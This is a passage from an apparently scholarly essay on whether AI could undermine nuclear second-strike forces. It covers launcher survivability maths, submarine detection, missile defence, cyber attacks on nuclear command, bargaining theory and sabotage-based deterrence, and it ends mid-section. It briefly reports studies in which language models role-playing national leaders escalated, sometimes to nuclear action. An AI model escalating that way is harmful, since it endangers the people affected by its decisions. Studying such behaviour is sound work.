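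Missiles fired between neighbours have shorter flight times, which is one reason Pakistan has more to fear from India's sensors than its distance from other nuclear powers would suggest. Even so, India has only about 190 warheads, or about eight for each of Pakistan's 24 Shaheen-II launchers if it used them all. Under the table's assumptions, eight warheads cover the distance a launcher can drive in roughly 13 minutes, so India would have to take its last look, decide to strike and have its missiles arrive within that time.

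A real launcher can reach fewer places than the circle implies, because a heavy truck usually needs a road. An attacker could avoid bombarding an area if a drone followed the truck or if the missile received new coordinates in flight. Conventional weapons might then be enough. But the drone would have to survive over hostile territory, and the missile would need a data link that the defender could not jam. The defender also has an easy response, because doubling the truck's speed quadruples the search area.

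### Why a small force is easier to disarm

Suppose a state has N launchers with one warhead each. The attacker destroys each launcher with probability p and intercepts each surviving missile with probability q. The expected number of warheads that arrive is N(1 − p)(1 − q), which is proportional to the number of launchers for any given p and q.

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of delivering its warhead. These values are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any state could achieve them. The table shows the results for forces of different sizes if each launcher survives or fails independently of the others. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the attack destroys either all the launchers or none.

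| Launchers | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives, independent | Chance that none arrives, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 90% |
| 24 (Pakistan's Shaheen-II) | 1.2 | 29% | 90% |
| 60 (North Korea, if each assembled warhead had a launcher) | 3 | 5% | 90% |
| 126 (all of Pakistan's land-based launchers) | 6.3 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 300 | 15 | About 1 in 5 million | 90% |

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and each launcher's survival is independent of the others, it has a better than one-in-three chance of escaping retaliation from 20 launchers and practically no chance against 300. The same sensors and missiles would therefore threaten a small arsenal far more than a large one. But to be 90 per cent sure that no warhead arrives, the attacker would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each launcher even against a force of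 20, and more than 99.9 per cent against 300.

The assumption that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently is rarely true. All the launchers may depend on one communications network, share one type of radio that gives away their position, or sit in the same few garrisons when war begins. An attacker that exploits such a weakness may destroy the whole force at once, so even 300 launchers offer little protection. Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. One decoy design may fool its classifier everywhere, or a storm may ground all its drones.

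In the all-or-nothing case, the average number of arriving warheads is the same, but the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 10 per cent chance of destroying none. If all 300 launchers survived, with the same missile defences, about 150 warheads would arrive. Real attacks would fall between the two extremes. A defender gains most from variety, such as different missiles, hiding places and communications, because one discovery is then less likely to expose everything.

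### Accuracy, sensors and the main survivability studies

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear forces have become easier to destroy, using geospatial analysis and unclassified models of attacks. According to their summary for the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance three decades later. The increase came from better navigation and missile guidance. They conclude that a plausible strike could now destroy even 200 hardened silos.

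Inside Science, which described the study before publication, gave the modern figure as 80 per cent. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos and the results are independent, about two silos survive at 90 per cent and about eight at 80 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, the chance that no silo survives is only 13 per cent. A third warhead for each silo would raise that chance to about 82 per cent.

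Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are making concealment less effective at protecting nuclear forces, just as greater accuracy made hardening less effective. The US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors and faster data processing. Their main example of where such capabilities would be valuable is a war in which North Korea began to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Greater accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads, and in some cases conventional ones, which would kill fewer people nearby. Pimpale draws on this work to suggest that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and that leaders might then be less reluctant to order it.

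Physicists challenged Lieber and Press's article in letters to the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (2018). Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted its point about accuracy, but replied that only Russia and the United States kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. They found its case on sensors much weaker, because it listed improvements in finding weapons without comparing them with improvements in hiding them. Alvin Saperstein added that the article identified no significant threat to missile submarines.

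Lieber and Press answered that many states keep mobile missiles in hardened shelters and control them from hardened command posts, so accurate weapons threaten mobile forces too. They agreed that countermeasures can work, so they expect rich countries such as the United States to protect their forces more easily than poor ones with limited technology. Their answer is strongest for smaller powers. The United States can afford new submarines and several kinds of missile, whereas Pakistan may have to choose between more launchers and better hiding places.

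MacDonald later supplied much of the comparison that he and Carr had found missing in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He modelled the use of radar satellites to track mobile launchers, against both a peer adversary and a weaker one. He designed satellite constellations, simulated how often they would detect a moving launcher, and calculated how an attacker would cover the remaining uncertainty with warheads. Tracking would require 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system.

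India's plan for 50 surveillance satellites matches the lower end of MacDonald's range. But his satellites carry radar designed to follow moving vehicles, and his estimate covers the whole cost of such a system. Fifty satellites with other sensors, or with gaps in their coverage of Pakistan, would not do the same job. His estimate also predates the latest AI models, which might make it cheaper to build satellites and read their images.

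A state can rely on a vulnerable nuclear force for a long time, as China has. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that this ability "has been and remains far from assured". China nevertheless regarded its deterrent as effective. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu attributes this to a strategy of "first strike uncertainty", in which China tries to keep an attacker from being confident of destroying every Chinese weapon. He adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough for the strategy to work.

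By this standard, the force of 20 launchers in the table might still deter, because the attacker faces a 64 per cent chance that at least one warhead arrives. A government that insists on assured retaliation would worry about the 36 per cent chance that none does. Governments using these two standards would therefore reach very different judgements about how much AI a rival needs before it becomes dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues that this judgement also affects how states adopt AI themselves, since those that trust their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt it in ways that speed up escalation.

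China's position has changed since the period Wu modelled. According to the Arms Control Association, new missile fields and 30 new silos at older fields have added 350 launchers to its land-based force. Carr and MacDonald's remark that only two countries rely heavily on silos is therefore out of date. The silos are vulnerable to accurate warheads, but aiming two at each would take 700, about 40 per cent of the warheads the United States has deployed. The attacker would also have to target every silo, even though some might be empty. No smaller power has built anything on this scale.

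### Submarines and the dispute over transparent oceans

A submarine at sea is harder to find than a truck because radar and most other electromagnetic signals barely penetrate seawater. Navies rely mainly on sound, but only low-frequency sound carries far. The sea distorts it, and ships add noise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater.

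Those who expect the oceans to become "transparent" imagine AI that merges faint evidence from many sensors, such as sonar, magnetic detectors that register a steel hull, and radar satellites that pick up the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale adds satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. He writes that certain frequencies can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, even a stationary one, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, since satellites can reveal its position only from time to time.

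Combining sensors can help because their errors differ. A wave that looks like a submarine's wake on radar will usually not disturb a magnetic detector. But processing can't help unless the sensors are close enough to the submarine to record a signal. Winter-Levy argued that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Fixed sensors would have to cover contested waters, where an opponent could sabotage them.

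A navy can also protect its submarines by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, jamming signals or feeding false data to an opponent's sensors. Russia and China generally operate their missile submarines near home, where their own sensors and drones can help keep anti-submarine forces away. Winter-Levy cited an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

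The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War, without modern AI, is a reason not to treat that forecast as certain. Lieber and Press point out that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy agreed that the Navy had become good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, but explained it partly by conditions that do not always hold. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and they had to pass through narrow waters, most famously between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, which reduced the area the Navy had to search.

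Smaller submarine forces give an attacker fewer submarines to find at sea. An attacker trying to disarm the United States would have to find every submarine at sea, any one of which might carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Britain guarantees only one submarine at sea, and an attacker could strike the others in port. A rival could therefore concentrate its ships, drones and analysts on a single vessel. Finding it would still be extremely hard, but the rival could wait near the base, try to follow the submarine out and keep track of it, rather than search the whole ocean. If Britain suspected this, putting a second submarine to sea would do more for its security than adding warheads to the first.

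### Missile defence after a first strike

To help an attacker, missile defences may only have to stop the missiles that survive its first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect US defences to cope with a lone intercontinental missile but not with a large salvo. A strike that destroyed 18 of 20 launchers would leave two missiles, which is close to the lone-missile case. Destroying the same share of 300 launchers would leave 30 missiles, probably too many for the defences to stop.

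Missile defence is technically very difficult because the system has to detect the launch, track objects moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, work out which of them carry warheads and hit those, all in less than 30 minutes. AI can help predict trajectories and distinguish warheads from decoys by combining data from several sensors. Winter-Levy also thinks AI might speed up the discovery of lighter materials for interceptors.

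To tell warheads from decoys, however, the defender's software needs examples of both, and the opponent controls most of them. The opponent can hide its real decoys until a war, or alter missile tests it knows the defender is watching, so that the software learns the wrong pattern. The defender would discover the mistake only when the missiles arrived. Decoys also cost less than interceptors, so the opponent can add them faster.

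Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme, tries to avoid part of this problem by attacking missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads and decoys. Its most contentious component is a fleet of satellites that would ram the rising missiles. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many satellites would be needed against different adversaries' missiles and what the satellites would cost. The target missile's burn time is a key factor.

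The reason is much the same as in the hunt for launchers. An interceptor can reach only missiles within the distance it can fly before their engines stop. Halving the available time halves that distance and cuts the area each satellite can protect to about a quarter, so the constellation has to be roughly four times as large. Satellites also keep moving, and most will be over other parts of the world when a launch occurs. A state with faster-burning missiles can therefore raise the price of the defence without building more warheads. Stein and colleagues add that the United States would have to keep replacing satellites as they fall out of orbit.

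In an interview, Winter-Levy said that a missile defence system potentially costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might block North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. This assessment is not an official estimate. If it is roughly right, the system makes most sense against small arsenals, where defences would also add most to a first strike.

North Korea could get around missile defences by launching from submarines. The missile expert Theodore Postol noted in *Physics and Society* in 2018 that submarine-launched missiles would eventually allow it to attack South Korea and Japan from any direction. Defenders would then need many more radars and interceptor sites. A state can also avoid missile defences altogether, as Russia's underwater drone Poseidon is meant to do. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that a desperate government might smuggle small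 nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance.

### Cyber attack on nuclear command

An attacker that could stop launch orders from reaching the missiles would not need to find them all. A cyber attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could blind early-warning systems, delay messages or make commanders doubt what their screens show. It is also the clearest example of a single failure that could disable many launchers at once. If all the launchers depend on the same network for orders, breaking it would stop 300 of them as effectively as 20.

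The attack does not have to do permanent damage. Winter-Levy suggested that it might give the attacker time to find more launchers and submarines. A 20-minute delay could matter greatly to a government that intends to fire before the first warheads land. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But he cites the vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI could help confuse such a system, slow it down or reduce its owner's confidence in it.

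Replacing old analogue equipment may increase the danger of intrusion. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that digital systems give intruders more opportunities than wired and analogue ones. AI could also aid physical attacks by tracking mobile command posts or guiding weapons against warning satellites.

The United States has more than 150 separate nuclear command systems, according to Lalwani. They include infrared satellites, radars, command centres and several kinds of communications. Some bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. An intruder would have to disable many of these command systems at once, and would probably need hidden access to them long beforehand. If the owner discovers that access, it may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

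The attacker would also have difficulty testing its software. It cannot use the real network without risking discovery, so it has to build a copy, which can be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The UK AI Security Institute runs AI models against simulated networks, which is useful for tracking their progress, but these public tests do not cover nuclear systems that are isolated from the internet. A high score would not show that a model could get into such a system, or that it could do so unnoticed.

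Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister, which they open if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. An attacker that destroyed the leadership in Moscow or London could not safely assume that it had prevented retaliation.

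Most of this evidence concerns rich states or the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are reassured by the hundreds or thousands of satellites that major powers operate, but Pakistan and North Korea have nothing comparable. They may have fewer independent networks, so fewer failures might cut off their forces. Or they may rely on couriers, landlines and local commanders who already know what to do, which would leave little for an attacker's software to attack. Outsiders know too little about either country's system to say which description is more accurate.

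### Cost, deception and the need for near-certainty

Most of the countermeasures so far are cheap, such as nets over roads, decoys, recorded submarine noise and faster trucks. A lagging state can use them without having AI as good as its rival's. In a war, it could also take more provocative measures, like attacking satellites so that its launchers can move through the gap in coverage.

AI may also improve deception. Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Horowitz cites, argues that it can increase uncertainty in war as well as reduce it. An opponent that knows or guesses which patterns a classifier looks for can imitate them with a decoy or disrupt them on a real launcher. A lagging state can test these methods on open models, although it can't be sure that the rival's classifier makes the same mistakes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that such a state might also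 use its own AI to insert false information into the channels that foreign intelligence services watch. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that adversaries may restore the balance with the same technologies that upset it, but that it is not yet clear how.

Pimpale argues in reply that disarming strikes have been out of reach because they were too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A state that pays $10 million for each interceptor cannot keep up with a rival that pays $1 million for each missile. If AI cut the leading state's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state still paid $1 million per missile, the leading state could build interceptors faster than its rival could add missiles. It could also afford the radar satellites and underwater drones that, like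 the interceptors, its rivals now regard as impractical.

His own figures support a smaller reduction. He examines two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

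Pimpale does expect some savings in production, because engineers could hand work to AI and some expensive components have cheap parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while its parts may cost only a few thousand. But technicians still have to weld, assemble and test the hardware, and he does not count on progress in robotics. Satellites and interceptors at half or a third of today's price would still worry a small nuclear power. But those prices would not reduce MacDonald's estimate of a few hundred billion dollars to a minor expense, and the cheap countermeasures he describes would work just as well.

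Those countermeasures could be less effective if AI advanced quickly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that rivals will notice new capabilities and respond, as they usually have since 1945, but accept that fully automated AI research might produce a jump too sudden for rivals to respond in time. A leading state might then briefly be able to find most of a rival's weapons, before the rival had changed its routines. New software could be installed across existing satellites and analysis centres within weeks, so the rival might have little warning. But new satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build, and other states would see much of that work.

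The attacker would still have to decide whether to trust the AI system's results. It cannot rehearse a strike on every launcher, submarine and command post, and any trial against the real targets could start a war. Lalwani asked her interviewer to imagine telling the US president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could compare the list with other intelligence, but would learn only after the attack whether the list had left out a submarine.

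## Why states misjudge the gap and distrust each other

A leading state can test parts of its own AI system before relying on it. Its rival has to judge the same system without access to the software, the test results or the list of targets. The rival may prepare for an attack that the leading state could not carry out, or overlook a capability that it does have. The leading state will find either mistake hard to correct, because proving what the system can or cannot do would expose its methods, and nobody can enforce a promise of restraint.

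### What a rival can observe

Missiles leave physical evidence. Satellites can photograph silos under construction, and a test flight shows how far a missile travels. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent test, because no instrument can show in advance what harm a model might do. Researchers are trying to understand how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

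An AI lead can also grow without any visible change in equipment. A software update that speeds up image analysis greatly shrinks the area an attacker must search for a mobile launcher, but an observer would see the same satellites in the same orbits as before.

Chips and data centres are easier to observe, but they show only what a state could do. A data centre can switch from serving online shoppers to sorting radar images within hours. Smuggling makes even the number of chips in China uncertain. Because private companies lead AI development, intelligence services have to watch commercial laboratories as well as arsenals, and work out which of the laboratories' products the armed forces use.

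Conventional and nuclear uses of military AI are also hard to separate. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to use AI to combine and analyse data from every branch of the armed forces. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate the nuclear command network (NC3). A Chinese analyst who learned that the Pentagon had improved the software behind it could not easily tell how the improvement affected nuclear operations.

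Armed forces keep their test results secret, and public benchmarks reveal little about military tasks. Even the state that owns a system may be unsure how well it will work. SIPRI warns that military AI can be biased and brittle, so a system may pass its tests and then fail against an enemy that behaves unexpectedly.

### Reasoning from the worst case

A lagging state may lose its deterrent if it underestimates its rival, but may only waste money if it overestimates it. Suppose the lagging state's planners see a 10 per cent chance that the rival can find their launchers. They value the deterrent at 100 units and would have to spend 5 units to move the launchers often enough to keep them safe. The expected loss from doing nothing is 10 units, so they should move the launchers even though the rival probably cannot find them. The same is true at any probability above 5 per cent, so evidence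 that the threat is unlikely may do little to change their behaviour.

States can fear many things about a rival's AI. Zatsepina (2026) notes in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that rivals may assume the worst about an opaque system's purpose, for instance that it selects targets for a first strike, or suspect that its owner has connected it to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Precautions can also alarm the other side. A state that moves its launchers out of their garrisons in a crisis may only want to protect them, but its rival may think it is preparing to fire. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe. SIPRI adds that the leading state may become bolder because it has confidence in its own AI. SIPRI also thinks that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American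 conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

### Private information

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle that states fight even though war destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the leading state would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The leading state can expect 60 from a war, and the lagging state 20. Both do better with any settlement that gives the leading state between 60 and 80.

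The room for agreement disappears if the lagging state does not know about the AI system that gives its rival its advantage. If it puts the rival's chance of victory at only 40 per cent, it expects 50 from a war and will concede no more than 50, but the leading state will not accept less than 60.

Fearon calls such hidden knowledge private information. It cannot explain war by itself, because both sides could avoid the losses of war by sharing what they know. But each also wants a better deal, so a weak state has reason to pretend to be strong, and a strong one may prefer to hide its strength until it can use it. Rivals therefore ignore claims that would be just as easy to make if they were false. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warnings had little effect on German leaders, whose foreign secretary had already predicted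 "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Japan had a different problem in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win a war. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much reforms had improved its own army. Most historians think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise, but Russia saw no need to offer one. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

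A state with an AI lead in cyber operations would face the same difficulty. If it has found a flaw in its rival's command network, it can prove this only by revealing the flaw, which the rival will then repair. Reassuring a rival is no easier, because to show that it cannot find the rival's launchers, a leading state would have to disclose the limits of its sensors, which would teach every opponent how to hide. The rival would still wonder whether it had seen all the sensors. Inspections involve a transparency-security trade-off for the same reason.

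Costly actions are more convincing than words. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and stationing forces abroad. But these actions are better at showing strength than at promising restraint, and some raise the risk of war.

Fearon himself doubts that secrets explain most disagreements about military power. If they did, leaders who see a rival stand firm in a crisis should sometimes conclude that it is stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case of this. He suggests that the complexity of war may matter more, since analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions. Such disagreement seems especially likely over military AI, because advanced armed forces have little experience of using it against each other. Two military staffs could examine the same model and disagree about how it would affect a battle, so even full disclosure might not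 make their estimates agree.

### Commitment problems and Powell's condition

Distrust would remain even if each state knew exactly what the other's AI could do. If a leading state promised never to use its sensors against its rival's launchers, no court could enforce the promise, and a later government might break it. The leading state could also exploit its advantage without attacking, by demanding more in every future dispute. Fearon calls such situations commitment problems, and argues that a declining state attacks less because it expects an invasion than because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

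In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out when such a fear makes agreement impossible. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. If they fight now, the rising state wins with probability p. From the next period on, its chance is p + Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the benefit, and the winner takes the rest. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when:

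Δ(1 − d) > d

The declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) per period if it fights now. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, leaving the declining state at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). Comparing the two amounts gives Powell's condition. The starting balance p drops out, so the condition depends only on how far power will shift and how much war would destroy.

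In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, an AI breakthrough is about to raise the leading state's chance of victory from 40 to 70 per cent, so p is 0.4 and Δ is 0.3.

| Share that war destroys | Lagging state's payoff if it fights now | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice | Shift needed to make war worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.37 | Fight | More than 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.44 | Fight | More than 0.25 |
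| 30% | 0.42 | 0.51 | Wait | More than 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.65 | Wait | Impossible |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.93 | Wait | Impossible |

In the first two rows, the leading state would like to buy off its rival, since war is wasteful for both. But it can hand over no more than all of today's benefit, and the rival will not believe promises about later periods. Bargaining therefore breaks down, as Powell (2004) shows in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. A sudden breakthrough is more likely to cause such a shift than the same gain spread over many years.

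The states in this model know how large the shift will be, but real governments have to estimate it. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the benefit, a lagging state that expects a shift of 0.3 will prefer to fight, even if the true shift is only 0.05 and waiting would be better. AI is hard to observe, and this makes the commitment problem worse.

### From preventive war to sabotage

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task, could lead to preventive war. If states believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to fight before a rival gets it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies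 Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and also concludes that there is a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems.

Powell's condition is a reason to doubt this when both sides have nuclear weapons. If a war would destroy at least half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make the war worth fighting, and a nuclear war would probably destroy much more than half.

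The condition assumes that war will be as destructive after the shift as before it. Suppose instead that war now would destroy half of the benefit, but that AI will soon let the leading state disarm its rival, with a 90 per cent chance of winning and only 5 per cent of the benefit destroyed. With p still at 0.4, the lagging state can expect 0.30 from fighting now and at most 0.145 from waiting, so it would fight. If war now would destroy 90 per cent of the benefit, the lagging state could expect only 0.06 from fighting and would wait. Preventive nuclear war would therefore make sense only to a government that expected to lose almost everything by waiting.

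Sabotage is more tempting because it is much less destructive. Suppose it would halve the coming shift, from 0.3 to 0.15. If war would destroy half of the benefit, successful sabotage raises the amount the lagging state can obtain from 0.65 to 0.725, while war would leave it with 0.30. Ignoring the cost of the operation itself, sabotage is worthwhile if the chance of it leading to war is below about 18 per cent. If war would destroy 90 per cent of the benefit, that limit drops below 2 per cent.

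Nuclear weapons therefore discourage sabotage too. But a government could easily persuade itself that disabling some servers carries less than a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. That estimate might be too low, because the victim may have only hours to decide whether the intruders wanted to ruin a training run or to enter its nuclear command network.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on this temptation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage it. They might start by spying on the project and secretly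 spoiling its training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the major powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable, for example by clarifying the steps of escalation in advance and building large data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on sabotage must detect and stop a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. A very large training run needs chips and electricity that spies might detect, but a better algorithm could let a rival make the same progress with less of both. AI also improves gradually, so it is difficult to agree on where ordinary research ends and a bid for dominance begins.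 A nervous state may therefore attack a harmless project or discover a dangerous one too late.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. A company can restart training from a saved copy, move the work to other data centres and improve its security after the first attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A saboteur that has to strike repeatedly, and harder each time, will eventually have to consider bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

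Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question a premise of MAIM, that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. If the winner could not, states that sabotaged a rival's AI project would risk war to prevent domination that would not have happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative to racing, alongside international cooperation.

MAIM applies less clearly to smaller nuclear powers. Several have skills useful for sabotage. North Korean hackers have stolen large sums from cryptocurrency exchanges, so an American AI company could not dismiss them as a threat. Britain and France also have capable intelligence services, but as American allies they have little reason to sabotage American projects. The United States or China could also punish a smaller power with far less fear of the consequences than if it punished the other.

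The theory addresses the wrong danger for Pakistan, which mainly worries that India will combine satellites, drones and ordinary software to find Pakistani launchers. India could do much of this with an open model it has already downloaded, so Pakistan could not prevent it by sabotaging anyone's training run. Pakistan would instead have to interfere with India's sensors, data or communications before or during a crisis. India might then reasonably fear that Pakistan was preparing an attack.

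### Different ideas of deterrence

A threat of sabotage or retaliation deters only if the other side understands it as intended. In a January 2026 article from Cambridge University Press, Zatsepina argues that states with different ideas of deterrence may misread each other more often once AI helps to interpret their actions. She studies Russia, using discourse analysis (a close reading of how people use concepts) to examine its military doctrine, its leaders' statements and other scholars' work. She makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making.

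Translators usually render the Russian word *sderzhivanie* as "deterrence", but it is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence centres on the threat of a response. The Russian concept also includes early, active steps to restrain an opponent, in peace as well as war, and combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, information operations and diplomacy. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy stresses the value of keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Moscow may therefore regard an action as deterrence while Washington sees it as preparation for an attack.

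Russian military theory also includes "reflexive control", which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent makes the choice Russia wants. AI could help Russia do this faster, but the opponent's warning software might respond to the altered information in a way neither government expected.

Human analysts already make such mistakes. Some in the West have argued that Russia relies on a "yield gap", meaning that the United States would have no proportionate reply to Russia's smaller nuclear weapons. Zatsepina cites the Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who found that Russia instead counts on the United States holding back because it has less at stake in a distant regional war. An AI system trained on the mistaken analysis could repeat the error with more confidence.

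Zatsepina's textual evidence supports the claim that Russian and Western concepts differ, but not that AI will widen the difference. The nearest experimental evidence comes from simulations, including a 2024 study, described by Fujimoto and Benz, in which five off-the-shelf language models played national leaders. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases models chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models produced similar results. Both studies tested general-purpose models in invented crises, not systems built around rival national doctrines, so Zatsepina's main claim remains untested. Her comparison also covers only Russia and the West, and India and Pakistan may misread each other for other reasons.

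### Reasons to expect less danger

Governments have an incentive to exaggerate their AI capabilities for prestige. In 2021 Russia's deputy defence minister, Ruslan Tsalikov, claimed that his country already had the potential to become a world leader in AI. Zatsepina is sceptical, and reports that Russia fears falling behind the United States and China. The real gap may be smaller than official speeches suggest, and rivals that recognise such boasts can discount them. Boasts are easier to recognise for a state that can watch the boaster's forces at war, as NATO can in Ukraine. A lagging state with poor intelligence may still decide that a boast is too dangerous to ignore.

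Slow adoption is a stronger reason for calm. If armed forces need years to absorb new software, as Perry World House argues, the shift in power in any one period will be small and Powell's condition is less likely to hold. The Pentagon's experience supports this. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the Pentagon to develop a framework for guiding investment in joint command and control and measuring progress. But if the Pentagon finds its own progress difficult to measure, a lagging state is unlikely to measure it accurately, and that state's fears may grow faster than the American capability.

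AI could also make a weak state feel safer. Zatsepina cites researchers who think it could make threat detection more reliable, help governments understand an adversary's motives, and let leaders practise crisis decisions in simulations. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have.

Her reply is persuasive for tools that two governments would have to share, but less so for early warning. Pakistan does not need India's trust to improve its own radar software. If better software helped its officers recognise a false alarm, they would have less reason to fire early, whatever they thought of India's AI. A crisis would become safer if Pakistan used the extra minutes of warning to check the evidence, but any remaining false alarm would become more dangerous if it adopted a policy of launching on warning.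 The states that most need reassurance may also have the fewest radars and satellites to supply such software with data.

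## How weaker states compensate

To keep its deterrent, a lagging state can build more launchers, scatter them and keep them ready to fire, develop new kinds of missile, or seek help from an ally. It can also change how it decides to fire, by launching on warning, giving commanders authority in advance, or letting a machine start the launch. A government can make these changes much faster than it can build weapons, which takes years, but they make a hasty or accidental nuclear strike more likely.

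### The price of more launchers

If an attack destroys each launcher with probability p, an average of N(1 − p) launchers survive from a force of N. To keep two on average, a state needs 2/(1 − p) launchers. If better sensors and software raise p from 0.8 to 0.95, each launcher's chance of surviving falls from one in five to one in twenty, and the state needs 40 launchers instead of 10.

North Korea's output gives an idea of how long that might take. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) cites open-source assessments that the country can produce enough fissile material for about 7 to 18 more weapons a year. The table assumes that each launcher needs one new warhead, that the state starts with 10 launchers, and that launchers survive or fail independently.

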